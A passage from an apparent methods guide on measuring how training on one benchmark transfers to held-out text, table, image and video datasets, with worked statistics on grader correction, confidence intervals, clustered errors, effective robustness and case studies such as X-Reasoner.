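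Each answer should get a strict score and a lenient one. *TABVERSE* (2026), a benchmark of tables in several formats, reports exact match alongside a rule that accepts any response containing the reference answer as a complete phrase or number. If training raises the strict score on a held-out dataset but not the lenient one, the model has mostly learned the expected answer form. If the strict score falls while the lenient score holds steady, the model probably still finds the right answers but no longer gives them in the expected form. If both scores rise by similar amounts, a change in answer form is unlikely to explain the improvement.

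Finally, people should grade a sample from each dataset without knowing which model gave which answer. The sample shows how often the automatic grader is wrong, and in which direction. Let t be the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, u the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and g the score it gives on the whole test set. The corrected score is

(g − u) / (t − u).

In *Beyond Case Law*, the grader marks 85% of correct answers (t) and 3% of wrong answers (u) as correct, so a score of 62.1% becomes 72% after correction. The hand-graded sample has to include answers from both the base model and the trained model, because training can change the form of the answers and with it the grader's errors. Grading a hundred answers from each model on each of six datasets, 1,200 in all, would take more than 20 hours at the pace of Chandak and colleagues' graders, who spent a little over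 a minute on each. A sample of a hundred would probably reveal a ten-point bias like the one on the legal questions, but not a two-point bias.

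## Turning scores into a measure of generalisation

The researcher has to turn several percentages for each held-out dataset into a measure of how much of the training carried over. The common measures can rank the same datasets in opposite orders, and some differences between datasets are small enough to be due to chance.

### Drop, gain and recovered share

Let S₀ and S₁ be a system's in-distribution scores before and after training, and H₀ and H₁ its scores on a held-out dataset before and after the same training. Let T be the score that the base model reaches on the held-out dataset after training on that dataset's own training data. Then

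raw drop = S₁ − H₁

transfer gain = H₁ − H₀

recovered share = (H₁ − H₀) / (T − H₀).

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher trains a system on a text benchmark and tests it on new text, tables and images:

| Test | Before | After | After training on its own data | Raw drop | Transfer gain | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text benchmark (source) | 60 | 74 | 74 | – | – | – |
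| New text | 55 | 61 | 70 | 13 | 6 | 40% |
| Tables | 50 | 53 | 68 | 21 | 3 | 17% |
| Images | 58 | 57 | 72 | 17 | −1 | −7% |

By raw drop, tables look worst. By transfer gain, images do, because they are the only test on which training lowered the score. The two measures disagree because the drop also includes a gap that existed before training:

S₁ − H₁ = (S₁ − S₀) + (S₀ − H₀) − (H₁ − H₀).

Training raises the score on the source benchmark by S₁ − S₀ = 14 points. Before training, the base model's score on the source benchmark exceeds its held-out score, S₀ − H₀, by 10 points for tables and 2 for images. Training raises the table score by 3 points and lowers the image score by 1, so the drop is 14 + 10 − 3 = 21 points for tables and 14 + 2 + 1 = 17 for images. The drop is larger for tables, even though their score improved by 4 points relative to images, because the base model started 8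 points lower on tables.

The same reversal can occur in real results. After training on VQAv2, PaliGemma had a larger raw drop on TextVQA (44.2 points) than on OK-VQA (38.0), although the training had raised its TextVQA score more than its OK-VQA score.

### Separating lost skill from a harder dataset

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, use a thought experiment to show that a drop in score can come from harder test data rather than poor generalisation. A model scores 90 on the subject area of its training data and 75 on two others, B and C, a drop of 15 points each time. A model trained on B's own data would score 80 on B, only 5 points more than the first model. A model trained on C's own data would score 70 on C, 5 points less than the first model, so the 15-point drop on C is due entirely to C's difficulty.

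In the notation above, their point is that

S₁ − H₁ = (T − H₁) + (S₁ − T).

The shortfall, T − H₁, is how much the system loses by training on a different dataset. The rest of the drop, S₁ − T, is the difference between the system's scores on the two datasets when it is trained on each one's own data. In the invented example, the drop splits into 9 + 4 for new text, 15 + 6 for tables and 15 + 2 for images. Tables and images have the same shortfall, so their drops differ only because of S₁ − T.

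Calderon and colleagues measured both the drop and the shortfall for 21 models on seven language tasks, in more than 14,000 combinations of training and test subject. For question answering, they divided a version of SQuAD into six subjects, such as history and technology. Across the tasks, they found that large drops often occurred because the test subject was harder than the training subject. They also note that the average drop equals the average shortfall when every dataset is used for both training and testing, because each dataset's in-distribution score then counts equally in both averages. Averaging over a full grid like Chao and colleagues' therefore cancels differences in difficulty, though these differences still affect the results for individual pairs of datasets.

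The recovered share divides the transfer gain by the attainable gain, which helps when datasets leave different amounts of room for improvement. It requires an extra training run for each held-out dataset, and some datasets have no training data. The amount of training data also affects T, so it should match the amount in the source benchmark, as it did within each task in Calderon and colleagues' study. The share can exceed 100%, as it might have for Chao and colleagues' system trained on Visual Genome, which scored higher on Visual7W than the system trained on Visual7W. When T is barely above H₀, the share is close to meaningless. For example, a gain of 1 point out of an attainable 2 is 50%, but a change in just a few answers could make it 0 or 100%. It is safer to report the transfer gain as the main figure and add the share where T − H₀ is large.

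### A gain that only the base model reveals

A comparison of two trained systems can hide the fact that one of them learned nothing transferable. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Visual Credit Optimization*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 38,870 reasoning questions with images, once with a standard RL method called GRPO and once with their own. Their method gives more weight in training to the words of an answer whose probability changes most when parts of the image are hidden. They then tested on five datasets outside the training subjects, with these scores in per cent:

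| Dataset | Before training | Standard RL | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA (photographs and outside knowledge) | 87.5 | 87.3 | 88.7 |
| SimpleVQA (facts about images) | 43.9 | 42.7 | 47.8 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 82.4 | 82.8 | 84.9 |
| InfographicVQA (infographics) | 55.6 | 55.1 | 59.4 |
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 89.7 | 89.1 | 91.0 |
| Average | 71.8 | 71.4 | 74.4 |

The new method scored 3.0 points higher than standard RL on the held-out datasets. Compared with the base model, the new method gained 2.6 points and standard RL lost 0.4. The four-billion-parameter version also lost 0.4 points under standard RL. Losses that small may be chance, so they are better read as no transfer than as harm.

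On seven of the reasoning benchmarks that Qiu and colleagues treat as in-domain, standard RL raised the eight-billion-parameter model's average from 52.6% to 59.2%. Subtracting the held-out average from that figure gives a raw drop of 59.2 − 71.4 = −12.2 points, which means the model scored higher on the held-out tests. This difference is meaningless as a measure of generalisation because the two groups of tests differ in difficulty and scoring. On the reasoning benchmarks, a question counted as solved if any of eight attempts was right.

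### The error of a score and of a difference

A held-out dataset is a sample of the questions its makers could have written, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. Suppose the system answers a random question correctly with probability p. Its score on that question is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which has variance p(1 − p). The average of n independent scores has variance p(1 − p)/n, and the standard error is the square root of that:

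SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

This formula is for answers that are either right or wrong. For partial credit such as token F1, the researcher replaces p(1 − p) with the observed variance of the question scores. If two scores are independent, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances, so

SE of a difference = √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n).

If each invented dataset has 1,500 questions, the error of the gain on new text is √(0.55 × 0.45/1500 + 0.61 × 0.39/1500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points. It is also about 1.8 points for tables and images. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way:

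| Test | Transfer gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| New text | 6 | 2.5 to 9.5 |
| Tables | 3 | −0.6 to 6.6 |
| Images | −1 | −4.5 to 2.5 |

Only the gain on new text is clear. The researcher can't yet claim that any improvement carried over to tables or that training harmed performance on images. This uncertainty also affects the recovered share. Even if the attainable gain on new text were known to be exactly 15 points, the share could be anywhere from 17% to 63%.

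A claim that training transferred better to one dataset than to another needs a standard error for the difference between the two gains. New text gained 3 points more than tables, but the standard error of that difference is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points, so the order could easily be due to chance. The 7-point difference between new text and images is unlikely to be. Testing more datasets also makes a false positive more likely. If performance didn't really change on any of six held-out datasets, the chance that at least one 95% interval excludes zero would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%.

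### Pairing the answers

The calculation above treats the two scores as independent, although the base model and the trained model answered the same questions. A question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so part of the luck in the choice of questions affects both scores alike and cancels in the difference. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends working from the difference on each question. If ρ is the correlation between the two models' question scores, the error becomes

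√(SE₀² + SE₁² − 2ρ · SE₀ · SE₁).

With equal errors and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance.

For answers that are right or wrong, two counts are enough, as in the paired test of text and image inputs. Here b counts the questions that only the trained model answers correctly, and c those that only the base model does. The gain, (b − c)/n, has a standard error of

√(((b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²) / n).

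Suppose that, in the invented table example, training corrected 150 wrong answers and made 105 correct ones wrong. The gain is 45 questions out of 1,500, or 3 points, as before. The standard error is 1.1 points and the interval runs from 0.9 to 5.1, which excludes zero, so the gain on tables is clear. If training had instead corrected 330 answers and made 285 wrong, the gain would still be 3 points, but the standard error would be 1.7 points and the gain would be uncertain. Both cases can give the same pair of accuracies, so a paper that publishes only the accuracies doesn't show which case applies.

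Pairing can't help with the raw drop, since its two scores come from different questions.

### Questions that share a passage or an image

Many datasets ask several questions about one passage, table or photograph. If the model misreads a table, it may get every question about it wrong, so 1,500 questions about 300 tables carry less information than 1,500 questions about 1,500 tables. In the extreme case, the model always gets either all of a table's questions right or all of them wrong. The effective sample size is then 300, and the true error is √5, or about 2.2, times the one calculated above.

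Miller gives a correction, known as the clustered standard error. For a transfer gain, the steps are:

1. For each question, subtract the base model's score from the trained model's score.
2. Subtract the average difference over the whole dataset from each result.
3. Add up these deviations within each passage, table or image.
4. Square the totals, add the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of questions.

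The clustered standard error sums the deviations within each table before squaring, so deviations in the same direction build up and unrelated ones tend to cancel. In results from Anthropic's models, the clustered error for DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, was 1.34 points, three times the unclustered error of 0.44. For RACE-H, which has English exam questions with about three per passage, clustering increased the error by only 10%.

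Table datasets need the same treatment. AIT-QA's 515 questions, for example, concern only 113 tables.

### Repeated answers and repeated training runs

A model that samples its words at random may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this prediction noise, and calls the variation from the choice of questions data noise. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces only the prediction noise. In an example of Miller's where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number cuts it by more than two-thirds. The answers must be averaged into one score per question, because treating them all as independent would make the error look too small. Miller also advises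 against turning down the model's randomness just to steady the scores. Doing so changes the system under test and can increase the data noise.

Another source of variation is training itself. Two runs with the same data and settings differ in the random order of the examples, and they produce different models. Wang and colleagues trained each of their five table-reading models three times, and the results show how much this matters on held-out data. The standard deviations between runs, in percentage points, were:

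| Dataset | Used in training? | Test questions | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiTableQuestions | Yes | 4,344 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| HiTab | Yes | 1,584 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| FinQA | No | 1,147 | 1.6 to 3.6 |
| AIT-QA | No | 515 | 0.8 to 4.7 |

Scores vary more on small test sets, but HiTab isn't much larger than FinQA, so size explains only part of the difference. A more likely reason is that the training data fixes how the model should handle familiar tables but leaves its behaviour on unfamiliar ones partly to chance. TabFact, which was also in the training data, is a partial exception, with deviations of 0.6 to 1.5 points.

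One run can therefore score a single model precisely but still be a poor guide to the training method. On AIT-QA, the models built on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B averaged 85.8%, and those built on Llama 3.1 70B averaged 82.7%. With three runs each and standard deviations of 1.0 and 4.7, the standard error of the difference is √(1.0²/3 + 4.7²/3), or 2.8 points, so the smaller model's 3.1-point lead could be due to chance.

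Three runs are a bare minimum. An estimate of the variation from so few runs is itself unreliable, so a 95% confidence interval has to extend 4.3 standard errors either way instead of 1.96. If the gain varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, three runs give the average gain to within 5.0 points and five runs to within 2.5. This interval covers only the random variation between training runs for a fixed set of questions. The choice of questions adds uncertainty that more runs don't reduce.

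### Averages that disagree

Researchers often average their held-out results, and the choice of average can determine whether training appears to help. The plain average of the three invented gains is (6 + 3 − 1)/3 = 2.7 points. An average weighted by dataset size counts every question equally, so the largest dataset affects the result most. If the image set had 18,000 questions and the others 1,500 each, the weighted average would be −0.2 points.

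Differences in size of this order are common. The 15 held-out datasets in a large 2022 comparison, discussed below, range from 674 to 16,980 questions. SearchQA, the largest, would make up 18% of an average weighted by size but 6.7% of a plain one. Since a dataset's size usually reflects its makers' budget and not its importance, the plain average is the better default. A plain average over four text datasets and one image dataset would still mostly measure performance on text, so it makes sense to average within each modality first.

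The geometric average multiplies k scores and takes the k-th root. It depends on relative changes, so a change of a given size matters more when the score is low. Suppose training raises one dataset's score from 60 to 66 and lowers another's from 10 to 6. The plain average rises from 35 to 36, but the geometric average falls from 24.5 to 19.9, because the first score rose by 10% while the second fell by 40%. This may be appropriate if each dataset tests a skill the system must have. But a single score of zero makes the whole average zero, and a change in answer form often distorts low scores the most.

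An average can also look more conclusive than the separate gains behind it. The plain average of 2.7 points has a standard error of about 1.0, so it is clearly above zero, although only one of the three unpaired gains is. This supports the claim that training helped on these three datasets taken together, but not that it helps on new kinds of evidence. A report should print the separate gains beside any average, because a single dataset can account for all of it, as with MERIT's average gain of 2.6 points.

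### People as the reference

When there is no base model to compare with and no training data for the new test, human performance can indicate how much harder the new questions are. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) did this for SQuAD in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. The models are now outdated, but the design remains one of the cleanest tests of a single change.

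The team repeated SQuAD's original procedure, with the same instructions, interface and pay, on passages from four sources: other Wikipedia articles, the *New York Times*, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of household goods. Each new test set had between 7,900 and 10,100 questions. Only the source of the passages changed. The team then ran more than 100 models that other researchers had submitted to SQuAD's public ranking. As a reference, the authors themselves answered about 1,000 questions from each set, after practising on 500 from SQuAD's training data. These are the drops from the original SQuAD, in points of F1:

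| New passages | Average drop of the models | Drop of the people |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 |

The small drop on new Wikipedia questions shows that scores on the original test set were still informative after years of competition on it. On Amazon reviews the models lost 17.4 points. People scored 92.1 there and 92.4 on the new Wikipedia questions, so the change of subject had almost no effect on them. Most of the models' drop therefore reflects a weakness in the models. This assumes that what is hard for people is also hard for models, which may not be true of slang or odd punctuation. The team checked answer types, sentence structure and the kind of reasoning required, but these explained little of the drop.

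### Effective robustness

Miller and colleagues also found that a model's SQuAD score predicted its score on each new set very well. A straight line through the models' scores explained 89% of the variation on Amazon and 97% on the *New York Times*. The Amazon figure rose to 94% after a probit transformation, which accounts for points being harder to gain near 100. The transformation replaces a score p with Φ⁻¹(p), the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies.

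Raw drops are also hard to compare between models without the probit transformation. Between SQuAD and Amazon reviews, an early system called BiDAF fell 21.0 points, from 77.2 to 56.2, and BERT fell 11.9, from 92.7 to 80.8. On the probit scale, the two drops are nearly equal, at 0.59 and 0.58. BERT scored higher on both datasets, but it was not more robust, because its drop was no smaller than its SQuAD score would lead one to expect.

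Effective robustness is the part of a held-out score that the in-distribution score doesn't predict:

effective robustness = H − Φ(α + β · Φ⁻¹(S)).

Here S is the in-distribution score and H is the held-out score, both as fractions, and α and β are the intercept and slope of a line fitted to comparable models. Six of the seven models in the team's summary for Amazon lie within half a point of the line with α = −0.58 and β = 1. The exception is XLNet, the top model on SQuAD with 95.1. The line predicts 85.9 on Amazon, but XLNet scored 81.7, so its effective robustness was −4.2 points. The human participants also scored 95.1 on SQuAD but scored 92.1 on Amazon, so their effective robustness was +6.2 points.

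*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to more than 350 models, from 11 million to 175 billion parameters, and to 15 held-out text datasets. Models fully trained on SQuAD followed one trend whatever their architecture, and size was not strongly correlated with robustness. Two training methods meant to improve robustness made no noticeable difference. Models given no SQuAD training, or only a few examples in the prompt, lay well above the trend. The best fully trained model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best prompted one, but the two did about equally well on the held-out datasets. As GPT models were trained on more SQuAD examples, from 16 up to 1,024, their SQuAD scores rose and their effective robustness fell.

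Effective robustness can fall even when training improves the held-out score, so that last finding doesn't mean the training hurt. Suppose the new text in the invented example followed the Amazon line. The base model scored 60 on the source benchmark, for which the line predicts 37 on the new text. It scored 55, so its effective robustness was 18 points. After training, it scored 74 on the source benchmark, for which the line predicts 53, and 61 on the new text, so its effective robustness was 8 points. The held-out score rose by 6 points, but the line predicted a rise of 16 from the higher source score. Part of such a rise in the source score may come from learning the benchmark's answer form, which helps little on other datasets. Effective robustness is useful for comparing how well different ways of training transfer at the same source score, while the transfer gain shows whether training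 helped at all.

The trend is also less uniform for individual datasets. Awadalla and colleagues found that progress on SQuAD brought little improvement on SearchQA, while DROP scores rose steeply once a model passed about 70 F1 on SQuAD. A line fitted to an average over 15 datasets can hide both patterns.

Later tests mostly confirm the relation between the two scores. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found it in GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 models trained on SQuAD and tested on the four newer sets. The paper also describes how to find the line without reference answers. The researcher trains several copies of a model and records how often pairs of them agree, on SQuAD and on the new questions. The line through these agreement rates has nearly the same slope and intercept as the line through the scores. When the copies started from different random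 values in their final layer, the predictions were off by 6.3% of the true score on Amazon and 3.5% on Reddit. When the copies differed only in which training data they used, they agreed too often on the new questions, and the errors were 16.2% and 13.9%.

*Question* (2024) also found an advantage for a model without benchmark training. It compared Llama 3.1 70B, which was not trained on SQuAD2, with smaller models that were. The trained models mostly won on SQuAD2, which adds unanswerable questions, but Llama won on three of five other datasets. Because the models also differed greatly in size and pretraining, this comparison can't isolate the effect of training on SQuAD2.

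Even for the same pair of datasets, the line can vary with how the models are trained. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on 2,048 SQuAD questions, each time changing only three neighbouring layers of the network. They tested on the sets by Miller and colleagues and on translations of SQuAD into other languages. A probit line explained at least 90% of the variation in 16 of 22 cases, but its slope became flatter as the trained layers moved towards the output, so improvement on SQuAD brought less improvement elsewhere. With only 256 questions per test set, each score is uncertain by two or three points, so the direction of this pattern is more reliable than any single slope. Before crediting a system with effective robustness, a researcher should therefore fit the line to models trained in a similar way and check that the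 system's distance from it exceeds the error of its held-out score.

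## What happens when models train on text and are tested on other inputs

Training a model only on text can improve its answers about pictures and videos. In the best-documented cases, the gains seem to come mainly from better reasoning rather than perception. The size of the gains depends heavily on which text the model is trained on.

### X-Reasoner: from text to images

In *X-REASONER*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that accepts text and images, and trained it further on text alone. In the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage, the model imitated 114,000 long worked solutions that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had written for mathematics, coding and science problems. In the reinforcement learning (RL) stage, it answered 57,000 mathematics questions and earned a reward for each correct final answer.

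They tested the trained model, X-Reasoner, on general and medical questions, with and without images. These are the accuracies, in per cent, on one test of each kind:

| Test | Base model | SFT only | RL only | SFT, then RL | Gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general, text) | 47.6 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 53.3 | 5.7 |
| MMLU-Pro-Health (medical, text) | 47.8 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 53.1 | 5.3 |
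| MMMU-Pro (general, images) | 38.3 | 40.4 | 40.6 | 42.5 | 4.2 |
| NEJM Image Challenge (medical, images) | 41.8 | 45.0 | 44.4 | 45.7 | 3.9 |

MMLU-Pro and MMMU-Pro are harder versions of MMLU and MMMU, and the NEJM Image Challenge is a set of medical questions about images from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. None of the four tests comes from the training data, so even the first row measures transfer to a new dataset.

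The effects of changing modality and subject look independent in these scores. Adding images reduced the gain by 1.5 points, and switching to medicine reduced it by 0.4. If these reductions add up, the gain on medical images should be 3.8 points, and it was 3.9. Such a close match is partly luck, because the prediction has a standard error of about 3 points.

Prompting the base model to reason step by step raised its MMMU-Pro score from 34.6% to 38.3%, a larger gain than SFT then added. Liu and colleagues also trained a version on the same questions with only the final answers. It gained 1.4 points on MMMU-Pro, compared with 2.1 for the version trained on worked solutions. With 1,730 test questions, that difference is too small to show that the worked solutions were responsible for the gain on images. The difference was clearer on MMLU-Pro, where the answer-only version gained 0.0 points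 and the worked-solution version gained 2.8.

SFT also lengthened the model's average response from 122 words to 946. RL alone achieved nearly the same scores with 232 words. Long reasoning caused a problem when Liu and colleagues trained the model on solutions to MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, because about 17% of its responses never ended. When the team forced the model to stop reasoning and answer, its score on MMLU-Pro-Health rose from 49.0% to 54.2%. The base model scored 47.8%, so most of the apparent transfer depended on forcing an answer at test time.

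### Mathematics or medicine as the training text

Liu and colleagues compared two kinds of text for RL, again starting from the base model:

| RL questions | MMLU-Pro-Health (medical text) | OmniMedVQA (medical images) | GSM8K (mathematics text) | MathVision (mathematics with images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | 57.4 | 86.0 | 24.7 |
| Mathematics | 50.7 | 58.4 | 88.8 | 28.1 |
| Medicine | 53.6 | 59.2 | 85.7 | 26.2 |

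Training on mathematics raised all four scores, while training on medicine helped most on medical questions and slightly lowered the GSM8K score. Liu and colleagues conclude that mathematics is an "anchor domain", whose long chains of reasoning carry over to other subjects. The evidence for transfer to images is strong only within mathematics. The gain of 3.4 points on MathVision is about three standard errors. On OmniMedVQA, the gains of 1.0 and 1.8 points are 10 and 18 of 1,000 questions, and either could be chance. The model trained on mathematics also wrote about twice as much as the base model on MathVision, so it may have improved partly by reasoning for longer.

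X-Reasoner also did well against four models of similar size that other teams had trained on images and text. It led the best of them by 1.4 points on MMMU, 2.3 on MMMU-Pro and 0.9 on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about charts and other pictures, and trailed by 0.3 on MathVision. Liu and colleagues infer that training on text probably provides most of what a model needs for reasoning about images. But these leads could be due to chance, and the models differ in more than their training data. It would be fairer to compare two copies of the same base model, one trained on text alone and the other on images and text.

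### How much of the gain needs the image

A model that reasons better from text might also get better at guessing answers without looking at the picture. To check this, Liu and colleagues withheld the images and sampled three answers per question from both the base model and X-Reasoner. They removed the questions that the models consistently answered correctly this way. X-Reasoner still did better on the rest. The paper gives no error bars, but its question counts and scores are enough to calculate them, treating the two models' answers as independent:

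| Dataset | Questions left | Base model | X-Reasoner | Gain | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 592 | 39.3 | 41.4 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,471 | 33.4 | 36.4 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| MathVista | 743 | 57.9 | 60.6 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| MathVision | 2,592 | 18.6 | 21.8 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| MMStar | 1,241 | 56.6 | 59.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Of the five separate gains, only the one on MathVision exceeds two standard errors. Pooling all 6,639 questions gives a gain of 2.9 points, with a standard error of 0.8 and a 95% interval from 1.3 to 4.4. The pooled result is fairly convincing, although the other four gains are not convincing separately. MMMU-Pro reuses questions from MMMU, so the two sets aren't independent, but leaving out MMMU changes neither the pooled gain nor its standard error. Pairing the answers would probably narrow the interval, while including variation between training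 runs would widen it.

The filter used the answers of both models being compared, so it could bias the gain in either direction. Removing questions that the base model answered correctly without seeing the image makes the gain look larger, and removing questions where X-Reasoner did so makes it look smaller.

The questions that the filter removed account for a disproportionate share of the original gain. On the four datasets for which the paper also gives scores before filtering (all except MMStar), training added about 307 correct answers across 6,670 questions. The filter removed 19% of these questions, but only about 160 of the extra correct answers were on the questions that remained. This calculation is rough, because the two sets of scores may come from different sampling settings, and the filter was designed to remove questions that X-Reasoner could answer. Even so, the unfiltered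 gains probably overstate how much the model improved at using images.

All of these results come from one family of base models, Qwen, which can improve on some mathematics tests even when the rewards are random. Repeating the experiment on another family would make the conclusion much more reliable.

### Why text might help with sound and video

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning*, trained the same base model both on text and on videos with sound. They first tested whether such models fail because they miss facts or because they can't combine them. They gave nine models about 4,000 questions, each asking for a single fact from a video. From the questions all nine answered correctly, they built about 5,000 new ones that required combining two or three facts. Average accuracy was 94.7% on the single-fact questions, 64.1% with two facts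 and 62.3% with three. Because the models had already found each fact correctly, most of the new errors probably came from combining facts, a skill that a model could plausibly practise on text.

The team then examined whether a model can improve at reasoning without changing how well it perceives. They measured the average loss, or prediction error, of a three-billion-parameter model on the single-fact questions and on the combined ones. Let g_E and g_R be the gradients of these two losses, meaning the directions in which changing the model's weights increases each loss fastest. Subtracting the part of g_R that lies along g_E gives

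r = g_R − (g_E · g_R / ‖g_E‖²) g_E.

A small step in the direction −r should reduce the reasoning loss while leaving the perception loss almost unchanged. On videos not used to calculate the gradients, such a step reduced the reasoning loss by 6.0% and the perception loss by 0.06%, while an ordinary step of the same size reduced them by 7.4% and 2.1%. Most of the improvement in reasoning therefore didn't depend on better perception. However, this result is for one small step, and thousands of steps could still affect both abilities.

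### Text training against audio-visual training

For the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which accepts text, images, sound and video, using SFT and then RL. In the RL stage, both versions received the same multiple-choice questions, but one received the videos and the other received written scripts of what could be seen and heard in them. Their SFT data differed, so only the RL stage isolates the form of the evidence.

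The table also includes a third version, which the team trained on ordinary questions about text passages. Its RL questions came from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2Wiki. All the tests use video and sound:

| Test | Base model | Trained on videos | Trained on video scripts | Trained on text passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily-Omni | 62.1 | 63.0 | 65.8 | 55.1 |
| Omni-Cloze | 21.9 | 26.5 | 27.2 | 26.5 |
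| OmniVideoBench | 29.3 | 36.7 | 37.0 | 31.2 |
| SocialOmni, "who" | 36.8 | 41.4 | 42.0 | 37.2 |
| SocialOmni, "when" | 57.4 | 64.6 | 68.9 | 59.8 |
| SocialOmni, "how" | 56.7 | 69.8 | 79.9 | 74.0 |
| Video-Holmes | 24.4 | 46.7 | 44.6 | 35.4 |
| Video-MME-v2 | 24.3 | 30.2 | 30.7 | 25.2 |
| WorldSense | 45.4 | 47.6 | 48.6 | 42.3 |
| Average | 39.8 | 47.4 | 49.4 | 43.0 |

Training on scripts raised all nine scores and beat training on videos on eight of them. It also took 284 GPU-hours, compared with 655 for videos. Almost all of the gain came from RL, since the average after SFT on scripts was still only 39.9.

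Training on text scripts beat training on videos by an average of two points, but that lead depends largely on SocialOmni "how", a test in which the model writes a short reply to a social situation and a language model grades it. Without that test, the lead shrinks to one point. It is safer to conclude that text scripts worked about as well as videos, at lower cost.

The same training on scripts also raised the average by 7.7 points for a smaller Qwen model and by 5.1 and 3.2 points for two Gemma models, which come from a different developer. Cheng and colleagues also tried text-only training for an agent that uses tools over several turns. Its score on a test with several kinds of media rose from 3.6% to 13.1%, close to the 13.3% that another team had reached by training on such media.

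### The cost to perception

Text training made the model slightly worse at perceiving. These are its scores on five tests that mostly ask what can be seen or heard:

| Test | Base model | Trained on video scripts | Trained on videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVHBench | 75.6 | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| MUSIC-AVQA v1 | 71.2 | 69.6 | 73.2 |
| MUSIC-AVQA v2 | 69.1 | 69.0 | 70.3 |
| AVQA | 88.8 | 87.7 | 90.6 |
| NExT-QA | 82.2 | 81.9 | 83.0 |
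| Average | 77.4 | 76.4 | 79.1 |

Scores are slightly lower on every test. SFT on scripts lowered the average to 73.4, and RL then recovered most of the drop. The components that process sound and images stayed fixed throughout, so the language model must have become worse at using their output.

Cheng and colleagues fixed this with a short RL stage on videos, which used about a tenth of the input that full video training needed. The perception score rose to 78.5, above the base model's, while the average reasoning score fell only from 49.4 to 48.5. Combining the two kinds of training can therefore produce a better system, but a test of transfer from text has to use the scores from before the video stage.

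### Was the best training text really ordinary text?

The scripts came from real videos and recorded sights, speech and sounds in order. Converting the videos to text had therefore already done some of the processing that a model would otherwise have to do. A model trained on such scripts learns about the content and structure of videos, even if it never receives a video.

Training on text passages, which is closer to what people usually mean by training on a text benchmark, helped much less. It raised the average by 3.2 points instead of 9.6, and the whole rise came from two tests, SocialOmni "how" and Video-Holmes. The average on the other seven tests was 39.6 both before and after training, because a 7-point loss on Daily-Omni offset gains on others. Training on text about general reasoning and mathematics did somewhat better, with an overall average of 44.6.

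Cheng and colleagues answer the objection by training on fully synthetic text. A language model invented episodes and wrote scripts, questions and worked answers for them, without using any video or sound. Training on this text raised the average from 39.8 to 47.5, four-fifths of the gain from real scripts. The content of real videos therefore can't explain most of the effect.

The form of the text might still explain the result, because the synthetic scripts also listed visible events, speech and sounds scene by scene, and many of the questions asked the model to connect something seen with something heard. The experiment supports the claim that a model can learn to reason about videos from text that imitates them. The results with text passages are more relevant to the broader claim that training on a dataset like HotpotQA carries over to video, and those results are mixed.

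### New subjects and tables

Even between text datasets, gains from RL don't reliably carry over. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) took 18 published models that other teams had trained with RL and compared each with its base model on 16 benchmarks of mathematics, code and knowledge. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the subjects covered by the RL training data and fell by 3.2 points in others.

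Results varied widely around these averages. Outside their training subjects, the models' changes ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24, and six of the 18 improved. Some of the largest changes look like changes in the form of the answers. On TabFact, for example, one model fell from 64.2% to 7.1%, far below chance, and another rose from 4.3% to 64.7%. The median changes, which are less sensitive to such cases, were +1.7 points within the training subjects and −2.5 outside them, in the same directions as the averages.

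Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment in which they trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with the same RL method, each on 40,000 questions from one area (mathematics, code or knowledge). No copy improved significantly outside its own area. Training on mathematics raised scores on mathematics tests by 3.1 points and lowered them elsewhere by 1.8, although it helped with code. The researchers conclude that RL gains carry over between tasks with similar patterns of reasoning, such as mathematics and code, but can vanish on less structured tasks, such as legal or medical questions.

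The averages support that conclusion better than the individual results do. After training on mathematics, accuracy on legal questions was almost unchanged, and accuracy on one of two medical tests rose by 2 points. Among the knowledge tests, accuracy fell most on FinBench, a finance test, from 52.0% to 44.7%. All three copies became less accurate on FinBench, including the one trained on knowledge questions. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training on a three-billion-parameter Llama model, its accuracy outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points. Results may also vary widely between runs. After one pass through the mathematics data, two runs with similar settings scored 87.1% and 72.6% on MATH-500.

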